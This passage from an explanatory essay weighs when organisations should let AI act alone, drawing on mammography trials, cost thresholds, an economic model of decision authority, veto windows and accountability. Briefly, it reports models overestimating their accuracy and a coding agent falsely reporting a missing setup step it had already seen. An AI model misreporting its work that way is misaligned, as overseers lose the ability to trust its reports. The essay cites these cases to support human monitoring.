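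A Spanish breast cancer screening trial of 31,301 women, summarised by the French Institut national du cancer, provides a test with live patients. AI sorted the mammograms by risk. Under the AI strategy, the low-risk ones needed no radiologist, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. According to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, radiologists would read only 36 percent of exams. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the strategy detected 15 percent more cancers than standard reading but recalled nearly 15 percent more women for further tests.

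The additional detections must have come from the exams that radiologists read with AI, because leaving exams unread cannot reveal extra cancers. AI assistance was apparently useful there, unlike in the fact-checking experiment. Every exam also went through standard double reading, so no woman depended on the AI alone, and the trial could not show how radiologists would behave if most exams really went unread.

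*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* provides figures for choosing the threshold. Among 99,489 Norwegian women, having no one read exams with an AI score of 1 to 5 would have cut reading by 55.4 percent and missed 15 of the 688 cancers found by screening. Also skipping scores 6 and 7 would have raised the totals to 70.8 percent and 21 missed cancers.

Suppose reading an exam costs $20. The first threshold saves about $73,500 for each cancer missed. The higher threshold saves about $67,000 per missed cancer overall, but the extra exams it leaves out save only about $51,000 for each additional one. A health service that put the cost of a missed cancer at $60,000 should stop at the first threshold, although the average for the higher one looks acceptable. (With only six additional cancers, the $51,000 is a rough estimate.)

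All these calculations depend on trustworthy confidence scores, and a language model's judgement of when to act may not be good enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, none of them among today's strongest, on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The accuracy at which they acted also varied. GPT-5-mini tended to act once it had a 53 percent chance of being right, while GPT-5-nano usually asked a person until the chance reached 91 percent.

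GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 65 percent of the time, rising to 87 percent when it was told how serious an error would be and allowed to reason for longer. An organisation can avoid depending on the model's choice by measuring accuracy during the monitoring period and setting the threshold for acting in separate software. It should also have people check a random sample of the automated cases, because a model may be confident and wrong, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) notes.

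### How the right to decide affects effort

People may work less hard when an AI has the final say, so their error rate can depend on who decides. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this with an employer, a worker and an AI. The employer and the worker each have a different favourite project, and some other projects are so harmful that nobody would choose blindly. The AI identifies the projects with probability E and then picks the employer's favourite. The worker identifies them with probability e, which rises with effort, and picks their own favourite. Whichever of the two has authority makes the choice if it has identified the projects, and otherwise accepts the other's pick.

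The employer's average payoff is

e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B if the worker decides,

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB if the AI decides.

B is the value of the employer's favourite project, and the worker's favourite gives the employer a share α of B. Likewise, the employer's favourite gives the worker a share β of what the worker would get from their own favourite. When the AI decides, the worker's findings matter only if the AI finds nothing, so the worker has less reason to look. In a simple version of the model, the worker chooses e = 1 − βE with authority and e = 1 − E without it.

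Suppose E is 60 percent, β is 0.5, α is 0.9 and B is $100. If the worker has authority, the worker identifies the projects 70 percent of the time and the employer gets $81 on average. If the AI decides, the worker's rate falls to 40 percent and the employer gets $74.40 on average. Giving the worker authority is better here because the worker's extra effort is worth more than the AI's closer match to the employer's wishes. If the worker's interests differ more from the employer's and α is 0.5, the AI should decide, because the employer gets an average of $68 when the AI decides and $53 when the worker does.

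A better AI can leave the employer worse off. With α at 0.9 and the AI in charge, raising E from 20 to 40 percent lowers the employer's payoff from $77.60 to $72.40, because the worker puts less effort into looking. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer might deliberately choose a less reliable AI, or one whose suggestions workers dislike. This advice no longer applies once the AI is nearly perfect, because the AI should then make the decision.

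How much this loss of effort matters depends on how strongly people respond to AI advice. It did little damage in the fact-checking experiment, but Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment with recruiters in which more precise AI advice reduced effort by nearly 40 percent. People made the final decision in both experiments, so neither tested what happens when they no longer do.

Workers who can choose when to delegate to AI may do so too often. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to workers saving their own effort while the organisation bears the consequences of errors. In the earlier example with $2,000 errors, letting the agent act costs the company $15 more per incident, but an engineer who finds supervising easier than deciding still has a reason to let it act. The organisation should therefore set the limits on delegation rather than leave them to workers.

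### Steps between advice and autonomy

An organisation can also give a system some power to act while keeping a check on it. The simplest check is human approval, as at Google's L2, but the problem then continues until somebody responds. Papapanagiotou and colleagues see this stage as either a temporary way to build trust or a fallback when a safety check fails.

With a veto window, the system acts after a set time unless somebody objects. This limits the delay but protects only against mistakes that people notice in time. Suppose people look at half of the proposals before the window closes and stop 70 percent of the wrong ones they see. If the error rate is 4 percent and each error costs $2,000, the expected loss falls from $80 to $52 per incident. Supervision adds $5, for a total of $57. Informing costs $70, so the veto window is cheaper if the extra delay and review cost less than $13.

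Restricting an agent to small changes that are easy to reverse reduces the cost of each mistake. If each mistake then costs $500, acting costs 4% × $500 + $5 = $25. Limiting how often the agent may act has a similar effect, because it stops the agent from repeating a mistake many times before anyone notices.

To allow for changes in risk, a system can automatically require human approval again. Google's safety layer does this based on whether the action concerns an open incident, whether it conflicts with another action, and whether other incidents or software releases are under way. In a widespread emergency, engineers can withdraw every agent's permission to act without approval.

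An early mistake may be another reason to withdraw permission. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to open a file in the wrong place after an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen that step in the code. Whether a supervisor should take over after the first mistake depends on whether that mistake makes another more likely. In the original example, if the agent's error rate rises from 4 to 10 percent, letting it act costs $155 per incident and the engineer should take over. Interrupting the agent has no benefit if the rate stays at 4 percent.

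Papapanagiotou and colleagues set these conditions for moving a system up Google's scale.

| Promotion | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| L0 to L1, assisted | Tools for automatic monitoring and investigation exist, and engineers use them |
| L1 to L2, acts after approval | The system reliably identifies and proposes correct actions, and has a safe way to carry them out |
| L2 to L3, acts alone within limits | The system is highly precise and reliable in well-defined situations, with strong safety controls |
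| L3 to L4, full autonomy | The system can manage a complex incident through several steps, from start to finish |

They call the move from L2 to L3 critical because, after it, nobody approves each change as it happens. The expected-cost rule can replace "highly precise" with a maximum error rate for each situation. In the original example, the agent's error rate must be below 4.3 percent of incidents if its errors cost $1,500, and below 3.25 percent if they cost $2,000.

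### Accountability and consent

Accountability can be a reason to keep a person in charge even where the rule favours the AI. A patient or defendant can ask a doctor or judge to explain a decision, and an institution can discipline a person who decides carelessly. When an AI agent acts, responsibility may be divided among its developer, the managers who set its limits and a supervisor who had little time to intervene. Google requires a permanent record that links every action to a particular agent. Such a record helps investigators establish what happened, but the organisation must still decide who is responsible.

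Keeping people in charge can lead to more errors. In the fact-checking experiment, having people decide every statement with the AI's help produced about 26 more errors per 1,000 statements than selective automation. Agarwal and colleagues predict that the difference would be about 37 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In medicine or the courts, such errors could harm the patients and defendants whom accountability is meant to protect.

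The argument also fails if the person is in charge only in name. Someone who must approve hundreds of proposals a day without time to examine them takes the blame for decisions they don't control. They need enough time and information to judge a proposal, and the authority to refuse it. Alternatively, an organisation can let the AI decide routine cases, make a named manager responsible for that choice and give anyone affected the right to a human review. This preserves much of the accountability at less cost, but it is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm because the review comes too late.

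Consent depends on who bears the risk. A household that turns on an automatic thermostat risks its own comfort, whereas a defendant does not choose the formula that recommends bail. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people often wanted AI agents to do much of a task while a person stayed involved or kept the final say. But these people, like the traders who preferred an adviser, were considering tasks in their own work and daily life, so their preferences do not establish what patients or defendants would accept from an institution.

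Informed consent also requires telling people how accurate each arrangement is. A woman attending breast screening might accept an AI-only reading if she knew it missed fewer cancers, or she might still want a radiologist to look. A service that can offer both can let her choose. A court can hardly let each defendant pick the more lenient decision-maker, so the choice there belongs to legislators and judges, who can be held publicly accountable for it.
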